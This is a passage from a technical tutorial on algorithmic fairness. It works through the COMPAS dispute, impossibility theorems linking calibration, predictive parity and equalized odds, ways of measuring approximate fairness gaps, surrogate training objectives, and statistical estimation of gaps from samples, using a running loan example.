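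The predictive values in the table are also less reliable than the error rates. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica kept too many reoffenders in its dataset, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This inflates the positive predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each of those rates covers only people with the same outcome. With ProPublica's overall error rates and the corrected base rate, about 52% of defendants with a higher-risk rating would reoffend, compared with the 61% that ProPublica calculated.

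### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two sides' figures with one equation. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write PPV for the positive predictive value. The classifier produces N × p × (true positive rate) true positives and N × (1 − p) × (false positive rate) false positives. Since PPV is the share of positives that are true, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true one. Dividing the first two quantities gives the same ratio, and solving for the false positive rate gives

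false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (true positive rate)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are the same for both. If their base rates differ, the first factor differs, so their false positive rates have to differ too.

The loan example shows the conflict from the other direction. Suppose the lender meets equalized odds with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the predictive values are

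group A: 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08) = 0.857

group B: 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12) = 0.727

14% of group A's borrowers default, compared with 27% of group B's. To raise group B's predictive value to 0.857 without refusing more applicants who would repay, the lender would have to cut group B's false positive rate to 0.089. Applicants who would default would then be more than twice as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

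The equation allows equal predictive value to hold together with equal opportunity, which concerns only the true positive rate. Equal predictive value is also compatible with equalized odds if a lender never approves a defaulter and approves the same share of repayers in each group, even if that share is only half. The PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups.

Chouldechova described the COMPAS error gaps as "a direct consequence" of predictive parity and unequal base rates, which explain most of the gap in false positive rates but not all of it. The base-rate factor p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so with equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. It was higher because COMPAS correctly flagged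 a larger share of black reoffenders (72% against 52%), and its slightly higher PPV for black defendants only partly offset this.

What would have happened if Northpointe had fixed the error rates instead? The adjustment of Hardt and colleagues, applied to ProPublica's counts, brings both groups to a false positive rate of 0.383 and a true positive rate of 0.616. It does this by changing about one in seven of the higher-risk ratings of black defendants to low, and about one in five of the low ratings of white defendants to higher risk, all at random. The predictive values would then be 63% and 51%, and Northpointe's critics could have complained that a higher-risk rating meant much less for a white defendant than for a black one. (Using the full ten-point score would require less randomness, but the equation would still apply.)

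### Calibrated scores

A judge usually sees a score, so a natural condition to ask for is calibration within groups, which is similar to predictive parity but applies at every score. A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% have Y = 1, and likewise for every other value. COMPAS scores aren't probabilities, so Chouldechova used a looser version, in which people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. COMPAS approximately meets this version.

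Calibration matters in practice. If a score of 0.7 means an 80% risk in one group and a 60% risk in the other, anyone who uses the score has an incentive to take the person's group into account. For a judge, that would mean treating defendants with the same score differently by race.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked when a calibrated score can also meet two balance conditions. People with Y = 1 must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with Y = 0. This is weaker than equalized odds for scores, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match and not just the average. Even so, they proved that all three conditions can hold together in only two cases:

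- The data allow perfect prediction, so that everyone's score can be 0 or 1 and always correct.
- The two groups have equal base rates. Giving everyone the base rate as their score then meets all three conditions, although it is useless for telling people apart.

The proof needs only averages. In a group with base rate p, let x be the average score of people with Y = 0, and y the average score of people with Y = 1. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so

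(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

For the loan groups, this means x = 1.5 × (1 − y) in group A and x = 0.667 × (1 − y) in group B. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, and the two lines meet only at x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. For example, if repayers average 0.7 in both groups, defaulters must average 0.45 in group A and 0.20 in group B. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to scores from a panel of human experts.

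The theorem is about scores, and its implications for decisions are easy to overstate. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, gives the condition under which calibrated scores and a single cutoff can produce a given set of decisions. In each group, the positive predictive value must be at least the cutoff, and the share of refused applicants who would default must be more than one minus the cutoff.

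The lender with rates of 0.80 and 0.20 passes this test at a cutoff of 0.5. It could score approved applicants 0.857 in group A and 0.727 in group B, and score refused applicants 0.273 in group A and 0.143 in group B. These scores are calibrated, one cutoff applies to everybody, and the decisions satisfy equalized odds. The balance conditions fail because repayers' scores average 0.74 in group A and 0.61 in group B, but this may matter little if nobody uses the scores except to apply the cutoff.

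In the same example, approved applicants in the two groups repay at different rates, as their scores correctly indicate, so calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) therefore starts from calibrated scores and works out which pairs of predictive values a decision rule can reach in each group, one for positive decisions and one for negative decisions. Choosing a pair that every group can reach gives predictive parity, but when base rates differ, it also means giving up equalized odds.

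### Keeping calibration and one error-rate condition

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) keeps calibration and relaxes equalized odds, requiring only one of the two balance conditions or one weighted combination of them. This is sometimes possible, but the method is unattractive.

Suppose repayers have an average score of 0.8 in group A and 0.7 in group B, and nobody can improve the scores for group B. To equalize these averages, the lender has to make group A's scores less accurate while keeping them calibrated. It can pick half of group A's applicants at random and give each of them the group's base rate, 0.6, as a score. Repayers in group A then average 0.7, but the average for defaulters in group A rises from 0.30 to 0.45, while in group B it stays at 0.20. Closing the gap among repayers has widened the gap among defaulters from 0.10 to 0.25.

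Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method does better. For a given base rate, calibration means that when the lender fixes one of the two averages, the other is fixed too. They also proved that if base rates differ, a calibrated score that meets two different conditions of this kind must be perfect, which generalizes the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

Withholding information can't always close the gap. The least informative calibrated score gives everyone their group's base rate. If group A's base rate is 0.6 and repayers in group B average 0.55, the lender can't lower the average for group A's repayers enough to match. Pleiss and colleagues had this problem with COMPAS when they tried to equalize the average score of people who did not reoffend.

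Suppose each defendant's score is the reoffending rate for their race and rating in ProPublica's counts. This score is calibrated and takes two values per group. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it averages 0.48 for Black defendants and 0.36 for white defendants. Ignoring all information about individual white defendants and giving each of them the group's base rate would raise their average only to 0.39, which would not close the gap.

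Pleiss and colleagues had more success on two other datasets. For income prediction, they equalized the average score of high earners across the sexes, which widened the gap among everyone else. For heart disease, they used a weighted mix of both errors, and the two age groups were already so close that little had to change. They concluded that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a relaxed form of both. For COMPAS, they thought it would be most useful to improve predictions for black defendants through more data or better features.

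### How far a tolerance helps

These results concern exact equality, which hardly anyone needs in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score meets all three conditions up to a small error, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The remaining gap from perfect prediction or equal base rates shrinks to zero as the error does.

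The averages give an idea of the size. Suppose a score is exactly calibrated, but the groups' averages may differ by up to δ among people with Y = 1, and by up to δ among people with Y = 0. Then in each group

y − x ≥ 1 − δ/(difference in base rates)

A perfect score has y − x = 1 and a constant score has y − x = 0. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and a δ of 0.05, repayers must score at least 0.75 higher than defaulters on average. For the two-value COMPAS score, y − x is only 0.08 or 0.09. At that accuracy, δ would have to be about 0.11, nearly the whole difference in base rates in the COMPAS data, so a tolerance helps least where prediction is poor.

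Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are much more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They considered yes/no decisions and asked for approximately equal false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values. They divided each rate into steps of 0.01 and counted by computer the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity for every pair of base rates. Allowing a gap of 0.10 instead of none raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. They concluded that a tolerance of 0.05 is workable when base rates differ by up to 0.10, and sometimes by up to 0.20.

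These combinations of rates are arithmetically possible, but they don't come from trained models. With a tolerance of 0.05, the lender with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 could move to 0.775 and 0.225 in group A and to 0.825 and 0.175 in group B. Its predictive values would still be too far apart, at 0.838 and 0.759. True positive rates of 0.75 in group A and 0.80 in group B, with false positive rates of 0.10 and 0.05, would bring the predictive values to 0.918 and 0.914, but that takes a better predictor. The lender could also approve hardly anyone, because rates that are all close to zero can't differ by much.

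The second part used five real datasets, covering school exams in Ukraine, students in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and a US census survey. For each of 32 combinations of outcome and group attribute, Bell and colleagues had an optimization program select a given percentage of the people, with at most 70% of the selections correct. They now compared rates by ratio instead of difference, and each rate had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a reference group. The program succeeded at every percentage for 15 combinations, at only some percentages for 14, and at none for 3. One of the 3 failures was loan default by education level, where base rates ranged from 10.5% to 25.4%.

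This evidence is weaker than it seems because the program knew everyone's true outcome when it made its selection. It shows that a fair list of people exists, but a lender that has to predict the outcomes may not be able to find it. In 12 of the 15 easy cases, base rates also differed by less than five points, and the theorem imposes little constraint when base rates are that close.

The ratio for false negatives is also easy to satisfy when the list is short. False negative rates of 0.95 and 0.80 pass, although the corresponding true positive rates are 0.05 and 0.20, a fourfold difference. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such models is still an open problem. But their result shows that the exact theorem is a poor guide when base rates are close, and they are probably right that many practitioners gave up too early on meeting several criteria at once.

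More recent work has put a number on a related conflict. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, showed that a decision can't come close to both demographic parity and equalized odds unless it predicts little or base rates are similar. The gap in approval rates plus the fairness gap (the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates) must be at least

(difference in base rates) × |true positive rate − false positive rate|

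in each group. For the lender with rates of 0.80 and 0.20, this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The fairness gap is zero, so the whole 0.12 appears as a difference in approval rates, 0.56 against 0.44.

All of these limits take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* drops that assumption, using a mathematical model in which people choose how to behave partly based on how a classifier will treat them. The designer first equalizes the error rates with randomized decisions, much as Hardt and colleagues did, and then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine or benefit, separately for each group until both groups comply at the same rate. Once the base rates are equal, equal error rates no longer conflict with equal predictive values. But two people from different groups who get the same decision may then face different fines, which would be hard to defend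 in a criminal court if the groups were racial.

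## Approximate versions since 2017: how large a gap is allowed, and how it is counted

Real classifiers almost never have exactly equal error rates in two groups, so anyone applying equalized odds has to decide how unequal the rates may be. Since 2017, researchers have usually set a limit, δ, on the largest difference in true or false positive rate between groups. The gap can also be measured in other ways, and whether a classifier passes can depend on which measure its designer picks.

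### The largest difference between groups

A classifier satisfies equalized odds to within δ if its fairness gap is at most δ. For two groups, the fairness gap is the larger of two differences, one for each outcome y:

|Pr{Ŷ = 1 | group A, Y = y} − Pr{Ŷ = 1 | group B, Y = y}|

Setting y = 1 gives the difference in true positive rates, and setting y = 0 gives the difference in false positive rates. For the lender, these are 0.15 and 0.10, so the fairness gap is 0.15. The lender satisfies equalized odds to within 0.15 but not 0.10.

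Woodworth and colleagues defined the gap this way for two groups in 2017. They wanted a condition that people could check on a finite sample, where exact equality is often impossible. For example, if group A had 601 repayers instead of 600 and group B had 80, a yes/no rule could give both groups of repayers the same approval rate only by approving all the repayers or none, because 601 is prime. Even if the rates matched in the sample, they would almost certainly differ in the population.

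Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, extended the definition to any number of groups by requiring every pair to be within δ. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, counted wrong decisions instead of positive ones, using the training data, and called the result the empirical fairness gap.

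Error rates and approval rates give the same gap. Approving a defaulter is an error, so for defaulters the two rates are identical. For repayers, the approval rate is the true positive rate, and the error rate is one minus that. The lender's approval rates for repayers in the two groups are 0.80 and 0.65, and its error rates are 0.20 and 0.35, so the gap is 0.15 either way.

### Three or more groups

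With more than two groups, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, for whichever outcome makes it larger. This is easy to compute for a finished classifier but less convenient as a constraint during training, because five groups form 10 pairs, which means 20 comparisons over the two outcomes.

Jagielski and colleagues therefore chose one group as a reference and compared each of the others with it, which takes only 8 comparisons. They describe the choice of reference group as arbitrary and "without loss of generality". That is true only if δ is zero, because two groups that are each within δ of the reference group can differ from each other by up to 2δ. For example, if δ is 0.05 and the reference group has a true positive rate of 0.70, groups with rates of 0.75 and 0.65 are both within the tolerance, but they are 0.10 apart. The same classifier would have failed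 if the group with a rate of 0.65 had been the reference.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, compared each group's rate with the overall rate among everyone who has the same outcome. The lender approves 532 of all 680 repayers, or 0.782. Group A's rate is 0.018 above this and group B's is 0.132 below it. For defaulters, the deviations are 0.023 and 0.077, so the largest deviation is 0.132. This is less than the 0.15 difference between the two groups' repayers because the overall rate includes group B's repayers, which brings it closer to their own rate. If the two groups had equally many repayers, each would deviate by half the difference, so here too a tolerance of δ guarantees only that any two groups differ by at most 2δ.

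*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) describes another option, which is to compare each group with all the others combined. With two groups, this is the same as comparing them directly. With many small groups, the largest gap allowed between any two of them again approaches 2δ.

A designer who wants to guarantee a gap of at most δ between every pair of groups can set the tolerance to δ/2 in any of these versions, but this also rules out some classifiers that meet the pairwise condition.

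A practical advantage of Agarwal and colleagues' formulation is that each comparison can have its own tolerance. A lender could allow a difference of 0.10 among defaulters but only 0.03 among repayers. Their method requires the set of people each rate covers to be known in advance. Equalized odds meets this requirement because a classifier's decisions don't change who would repay. Predictive parity doesn't, because it compares approved applicants, and the classifier determines who is approved.

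### Averages and ratios

Some measures combine the two error rates or compare them by division.

| Way of counting | Loan example |
|---|---|
| Largest difference between groups | 0.15 |
| Largest deviation from the overall rate | 0.132 |
| Average of the two absolute differences | 0.125 |
| Ratio of true positive rates | 0.81 |
| Ratio of false positive rates | 0.50 |

A tolerance on the average absolute difference allows one of the two rates to differ between groups by up to twice the tolerance. If the average may be up to 0.05, the true positive rates can differ by 0.10 as long as the false positive rates match.

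A more serious problem arises if the average keeps the signs of the differences. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, give the formula for this measure, the average odds difference:

½ × [(false positive rate in A − false positive rate in B) + (true positive rate in A − true positive rate in B)]

The lender also scores 0.125 on this measure, because both of its rates are higher in group A. But suppose group A had a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, while group B had 0.70 and 0.20. The classifier would then be worse at judging group B, refusing a larger share of its repayers and approving a larger share of its defaulters, but the signed average would be zero because the differences, 0.10 and −0.10, cancel out.

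A signed average of zero means only that the two rates have the same sum in each group. The sum shows how lenient the classifier is with a group, but not how well it tells repayers from defaulters. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the signed average covers only part of equalized odds, and they also measure the difference in true positive rates. If both measures are zero, equalized odds holds exactly.

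Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the documentation of an open-source fairness toolkit, defines one summary based on differences and another based on ratios. The difference summary is the larger of the two differences, which for the lender is 0.15 and comes from the true positive rates. The ratio summary is the smaller of the two ratios, which for the lender is 0.50 and comes from the false positive rates. A lender trying to fix its worst disparity would therefore start with repayers if it used differences and with defaulters if it used ratios.

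Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, recommend using ratios unless the application gives a reason not to. They give the example of a tool that wrongly labels 2% of Black people and 1% of white people as likely to reoffend. The difference is only 0.01, but Black people are twice as likely to be wrongly labelled. They also point out that

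1 − ratio = difference/(larger of the two rates)

Since no rate is above 1, one minus the ratio is never smaller than the difference. Requiring a ratio of at least 0.95 therefore guarantees a difference of at most 0.05, but requiring a difference of at most 0.05 sets no lower limit on the ratio. Yeh and colleagues asked five research teams why they had used differences, and all five answered that earlier papers had done so.

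However, a ratio depends on which decision one counts. The lender's ratio for repayers is 0.65/0.80 = 0.81 for approvals but 0.20/0.35 = 0.57 for refusals. The difference is 0.15 either way. The recommendation is most convincing when the counted event is rare and clearly harmful, like a false accusation. For loans it is less clear whether to count approvals or refusals, and a designer could choose whichever gives the better figure.

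### Should small cells count for less?

All the measures so far use rates within a cell, meaning the people who share one group and one true outcome, so a cell with very few people can determine the gap. In a toy example from Fairlearn's documentation, with 18 people in three groups, the fairness gap is 1.0, the largest possible value. One group has only one person with Y = 0, who received a negative decision, so that group's false positive rate is 0. Another group's rate is 1, based on two people. If the one person in the first group had received a positive decision, the gap would have been 0.33.

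Woodworth and colleagues argued against the obvious remedy, which is to multiply each difference by the cell's share of the population. With that weighting, a classifier can treat the people in a cell arbitrarily badly and still pass if the cell contains less than δ of the population. Group B's repayers are 80 of the 1,200 applicants, or 6.7%, so their difference of 0.15 would become 0.01. The lender could refuse all 80 while approving 80% of group A's repayers, and the weighted difference would be 0.053. Woodworth and colleagues also argued that unweighted rates encourage institutions to collect enough data on minorities, since otherwise the institutions can't show that they meet the tolerance.

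Michael Kearns and co-authors nevertheless weighted gaps by group size in 2018, because they wanted to protect every subgroup that combines several attributes, such as older women of a particular ethnicity, rather than only a few named groups. Ten yes/no attributes define 59,049 such combinations, counting those that leave some attributes open. Many would contain hardly anyone, and some would have extreme error rates purely by chance, so almost every classifier would fail an unweighted test. Weighting by size limits the guarantee to what the data can support, but it gives small subgroups very little protection.

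The two positions are compatible. For a short list of groups that the law or common sense singles out, Woodworth and colleagues' argument seems stronger, because the test is meant to protect minorities. Kearns also co-wrote the 2019 paper by Jagielski and colleagues, which covers a limited number of groups and doesn't weight them.

Their paper also shows how serious the drawbacks of an unweighted definition can be. They add random noise to the counts behind a classifier's error rates, so that the adjusted classifier reveals almost nothing about any individual's race. The noise can increase the gap, and their bound on the increase depends on the smallest cells. For the 1,200 loan applicants, with a privacy parameter of 1 and η = 0.05, the bound is useless because it allows the difference in true positive rates to exceed δ by 0.68. With 100 times as many applicants in the same proportions,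 the allowed excess falls to 0.005.

Another drawback is that the few people in a small cell strongly influence the model. Chang and colleagues studied attackers who can add examples to the training data. The attackers added examples mainly to the smallest group, with that group's rarer outcome, and keeping the rates equal then made the constrained model less accurate on the majority. The damage was greatest when δ was zero.

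### Why training often uses a weaker condition

Woodworth and colleagues proved that finding a good linear classifier is still hard when a gap is allowed. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of a person's features and approves anyone whose total is above zero. They measured performance by the hinge loss, a common substitute for the number of errors. This loss increases as a person's score moves further onto the wrong side of zero.

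Let L* be the lowest hinge loss of any linear classifier whose decisions satisfy equalized odds. The theorem is that finding a classifier with a hinge loss of at most L* + ε and a fairness gap of at most δ takes exponential time in the worst case, whenever ε and δ are both below 1/8. This holds even if the classifier found can be nonlinear. The proof assumes that refuting random K-XOR formulas is hard. In that problem, the input is a large random set of equations about whether an odd or even number of certain yes/no variables are true, and the task is to certify that no assignment satisfies nearly all of them.

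The argument starts from an ordinary classification problem already known to be hard under this assumption, and the people in it form one group. It then adds a second group with only two kinds of people, in proportions chosen so that a low-loss classifier can equalize the error rates only by predicting the first group well. A fast method for fair classification would therefore also solve the hard problem.

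This is a worst-case result, and real loan data may be much easier. Agarwal and colleagues' training algorithm avoids the difficulty by assuming access to a subroutine that solves ordinary classification problems with weighted examples. In practice, the subroutine is a standard learning method that usually works well but offers no guarantee.

Woodworth and colleagues instead proposed a weaker condition, equalized correlations. For a score R, it requires

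σ_RA × σ_Y² = σ_RY × σ_YA

Here σ_RA is the covariance of the score and the group, which measures how strongly the two vary together, and σ_Y² is the variance of the outcome. Dividing both sides by σ_Y² shows that the score may be related to the group only as much as each one's relationship with the outcome implies. This is Darlington's condition from 1971 in different notation.

The lender's decisions do not meet this condition. The covariance between approval (R = 1) and membership in group A (A = 1) is 0.033, and differences in repayment account for only half of it.

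For a linear score, the condition is a single linear equation in the weights, so the best score is easy to compute. If the aim is to minimize squared error, it is no worse to train without the condition and correct the score afterwards, using only the score and the group. By contrast, Woodworth and colleagues gave examples in which post-processing for equalized odds fails badly.

Equalized correlations is equivalent to equalized odds for linear scores when the features, the group and the outcome are jointly Gaussian. Each then follows a bell curve, the relationships between them are linear, and quantities with no remaining correlation are independent. However, this requires the group and the outcome to be continuous, like age and income, which excludes race and loan default.

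For yes/no decisions and two groups, the condition has the same weakness as the signed average. It reduces to

0.059 × (difference in true positive rates) + 0.077 × (difference in false positive rates) = 0

where the weights come from the cell sizes in the loan example. A lender would satisfy it if group B's true positive rate were 0.13 lower than group A's and its false positive rate 0.10 higher.

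### When a substitute holds but the gap stays large

Most models learn by making many small adjustments, each of which has to improve the result slightly. This doesn't work directly with approval rates, because a small change in someone's score usually leaves the decision the same and occasionally reverses it. Designers therefore replace the decision with a smoother function of the person's distance from the threshold.

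One popular substitute, from Muhammad Bilal Zafar and co-authors, limits the covariance between this distance and the group. As Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, explain, this is equivalent to comparing the groups' average distances. A few extreme scores can then hide a large gap. Suppose there are ten repayers in each group:

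- In group A, nine are 1 point above the threshold and one is 9 points below it.
- In group B, nine are 1 point below the threshold and one is 9 points above it.

Both averages are zero, so the substitute holds exactly, but the true positive rates are 0.9 and 0.1.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, identified a related flaw. Adding the same amount to everyone's score doesn't change the difference between the averages, but it can change the true gap considerably. In the example above, adding 2 points to every score raises the true positive rate in group B to 1.0 and leaves group A at 0.9. The gap falls from 0.8 to 0.1, while the substitute stays at zero.

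Their experiments covered demographic parity and equal opportunity. On US census data, varying the tolerance on the covariance substitute while training a flexible model did not affect the actual difference in approval rates. They explain that a flexible model can satisfy the substitute by changing a few people's scores by a lot, which barely affects the approval rates. The substitute worked better for simpler models, which have less freedom to do this.

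A different method uses an upper and a lower bound on the true difference. On a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could satisfy both bounds for any tolerance up to 1.13, even though the true difference can never exceed 1.

Their method uses a substitute only as a penalty during training and measures the true difference afterwards. It then adjusts the weight of the penalty and retrains until the difference is close to zero. Across six datasets, it was among the fairest methods. However, it adjusts only one weight, which suits equal opportunity but generally isn't enough to equalize two rates at once.

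Another approach is to make the substitute more like a real decision. The sigmoid function, for example, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the threshold, so an extreme score can't count for more than 1. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, used such functions to limit the ratio of selection rates on census and law school data. The trained models missed the target by a wide margin with an ordinary sigmoid but matched it closely with one 50 times steeper. Limiting the covariance gave no direct control over the ratio, because it was hard to tell which covariance corresponded to the desired value.

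There is a simple reason why steepness helps. If everyone's smoothed decision is within g of 0 or 1, and the smoothed difference is at most s, then the true difference is at most

(s + g)/(1 − g)

For s = 0.05 and g = 0.02, the bound is 0.071. Khatti and colleagues give the bound as s + g, which is slightly too small. The bound is useful only if few people remain close to the threshold. The covariance substitute has no such bound, because distances have no upper limit.

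The most recent theory is more favorable to substitutes. In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied training that minimizes an accuracy loss combined with a weighted fairness term, using smooth substitutes for both. They derived equations for the slopes of the substitutes at the threshold. If the slopes satisfy these equations, and the weight on fairness isn't so large that the combined objective has no minimum, training recovers the best decisions for that weight. This doesn't contradict the earlier failures, because the result assumes unlimited data and places no restriction on the form of the model. It also covers only demographic parity and equal opportunity. Because the designer chooses a weight instead of a δ, someone still has to measure the actual gap after training.

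### What a tolerance buys, and how to choose one

Allowing a small gap can prevent a large loss of accuracy. If the lender post-processes its yes/no decisions as before but allows a gap of δ, the lowest expected number of errors is as follows.

| δ | Expected errors among 1,200 applicants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 308 | 74.4% |
| 0.05 | 275 | 77.1% |
| 0.10 | 251 | 79.0% |
| 0.15 | 240 | 80.0% |

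The first 0.05 avoids about 32 errors, and the last 0.05 only about 11.

Woodworth and colleagues proved that post-processing can make any yes/no classifier with a fairness gap of at most δ satisfy equalized odds exactly, while raising its error rate by at most δ. Post-processing can move both groups to the higher of their two false positive rates and the lower of their two true positive rates, which are 0.20 and 0.65 for the lender. No rate worsens by more than δ, so the share of applicants who newly receive a wrong decision is at most δ. For the lender, this limit is 180 extra errors, and the best adjustment causes 68. A designer who reduces the gap to 0.02 during training can therefore remove the rest by post-processing and lose at most two percentage points of accuracy.

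The mathematics doesn't determine which δ is acceptable, but it does suggest a minimum, because a tolerance smaller than the sampling error would reject classifiers for differences due to chance. Woodworth and colleagues set the tolerance during training in proportion to the sampling error in the smallest cell, and Agarwal and colleagues add an allowance for sampling error to the designer's chosen tolerance. A lender has to choose a single tolerance, but researchers comparing methods can report results for a range of them, as Cruz and Hardt did.

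The four-fifths rule in US employment law sets an official threshold for the ratio of selection rates, which doesn't determine the fairness gap. The lender with rates of 0.80 and 0.20 in both groups has a fairness gap of zero but fails the rule, because the ratio of its approval rates is 0.79. The lender that met demographic parity by running a lottery in group B passes with a ratio of 1, although its fairness gap is 0.36.

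Applying the number to error rates also works poorly. The original lender would pass on the share of repayers it approves (0.81) but fail on the share it refuses (0.57). Fairlearn calls the rule invalid outside federal employment law, and even there a violation is only initial evidence of discrimination, which a court would examine further.

Fairlearn recommends starting from the harm a system could do to people. Converting δ into a number of people makes that harm easier to judge. If group B has 10,000 applicants who would repay, and its true positive rate is 0.05 lower than group A's, then 500 more of them are refused than would be at group A's rate. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much a refusal harms them and whether they can borrow elsewhere. The answer may differ for false positives, so it makes sense to set a separate tolerance for each rate.

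## Estimating the gap of a finished classifier from a sample

Hardt and colleagues left sampling error out of their 2016 paper because they expected a sample to give very accurate estimates of the eight frequencies if the groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced. But groups and outcomes are often unbalanced. If the 1,200 loan applicants are a sample, for example, the estimate of group B's true positive rate is based on only 80 people.

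Woodworth and colleagues gave up on exact equality because nobody can ensure or verify it from a sample. The problem is clearest when the sample includes very few repayers from each group. With two repayers from one group and three from another, the observed true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the two rates can match only at 0 or 1. A classifier that approves exactly half of all repayers in both groups would look unequal in about 94% of such samples. An auditor can still estimate the gap and work out how wrong the estimate might be.

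### The empirical fairness gap

The obvious estimate replaces each population rate with the share observed in the sample. For outcome y and group a, let n_ya be the number of people in that cell of the sample, and k_ya the number of them who get the decision Ŷ = 1. For two groups,

empirical fairness gap = the larger, over y = 0 and y = 1, of |k_yA/n_yA − k_yB/n_yB|

Chang and colleagues, who named this quantity, computed it on the training data, which the model had already been fitted to. The statistics are simpler if the sample is drawn after the classifier is finished, because each person in a cell is then an independent draw whose chance of approval is that cell's true approval rate.

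The lender's sample contains 600 repayers and 400 defaulters in one group, and 80 repayers and 120 defaulters in the other. The empirical gap is 0.15, which comes from the repayers.

### How many people a test needs

Woodworth and colleagues proved a bound on the error of this estimate. Let n be the sample size and P the rarest cell's share of the population. If n is above 8 ln(8/η)/P, then with probability at least 1 − η the empirical gap differs from the population gap by at most

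2 × √(ln(16/η)/(n × P))

For the lender, P is 1/15 and n × P is 80. With η = 0.05 the bound is 0.54, so the population gap could be anything from 0 to 0.69.

They also proposed a test for discrimination, which finds a violation if the empirical gap is above δ/2. With probability at least 1 − η, it passes a classifier with a gap of zero and fails one with a gap of δ or more, provided that

n > 16 ln(32/η)/(δ² × P)

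It gives no guarantee for gaps between zero and δ. With η = 0.05 and the lender's rarest cell, the formula requires a sample of about 155,000 people, including roughly 10,300 from that cell, to distinguish a gap of zero from a gap of 0.1.

Few auditors have that many, but the figure is a worst case. It holds for any error rates, and the proof uses several inequalities that each loosen the bound. If the true rates are near 0.80 and 0.20, the normal approximation suggests that about 5,000 people in the same proportions would be enough. The formula is more informative about how the required sample grows. Halving δ quadruples it, halving the rarest cell's share doubles it, and halving η adds only about 11%.

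An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the lender's true positive gap is also much narrower than the worst-case bound:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/600 + 0.65 × 0.35/80) = 0.15 ± 0.11

About 91% of the variance under the square root comes from group B's 80 repayers, so even an unlimited number of group A repayers would only reduce the margin from 0.109 to 0.105. For the false positive gap, the interval is 0.10 ± 0.07.

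The fairness gap is the larger of the two differences, so an interval for it has to allow for errors in both. One simple method is to compute a 97.5% interval for each difference, which gives 0.15 ± 0.125 and 0.10 ± 0.076. The population gap is then between about 0.025 and 0.275 with at least 95% confidence. The lender might therefore meet a tolerance of 0.05 or fail to meet one of 0.25.

Each rate is computed within a single cell, so an auditor with records of past outcomes doesn't have to sample the cells in proportion to their size. Sampling 300 people from each cell instead of using the lender's mix would keep the total at 1,200 but reduce the margin on the true positive gap from 0.11 to 0.07.

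For the same reason, an estimate can remain valid when base rates change. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) proved in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that a classifier's true and false positive rates stay the same if only the share of people with Y = 1 changes within each group. If group B's base rate fell from 0.40 to 0.30, its true and false positive rates would still be 0.65 and 0.10, although its approval rate would drop from 0.32 to 0.265 and its positive predictive value from 0.81 to 0.74. This assumes that the people in each cell are the same kind of people as before. The assumption would fail if, for example, applicants with good records started to default in a recession.

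### Why the estimate is too high on average

The gap computed from the four observed rates is too large on average, even though each rate is right on average. The gap is a maximum of absolute differences, so chance differences in either direction can raise it, and it can't be negative.

Take a perfectly fair classifier, with rates of 0.80 and 0.20 in both groups, and the lender's cell sizes. The normal approximation gives the average empirical gap:

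√(2/π) × √(0.16 × (1/600 + 1/80 + 1/400 + 1/120)) = 0.80 × 0.063 = 0.05

(The 0.16 is 0.80 × 0.20, which is the same for repayers and defaulters.) If a tolerance of 0.05 were applied directly to the empirical gap, this classifier would fail in nearly half of all samples. The gap would exceed 0.10 in only about 5% of them, which is decent evidence that the original lender's gap of 0.15 isn't all due to chance. The bias is smaller when the true gap is large. If the lender's true rates equaled the observed ones, the true gap would be 0.15 and the average estimate about 0.158.

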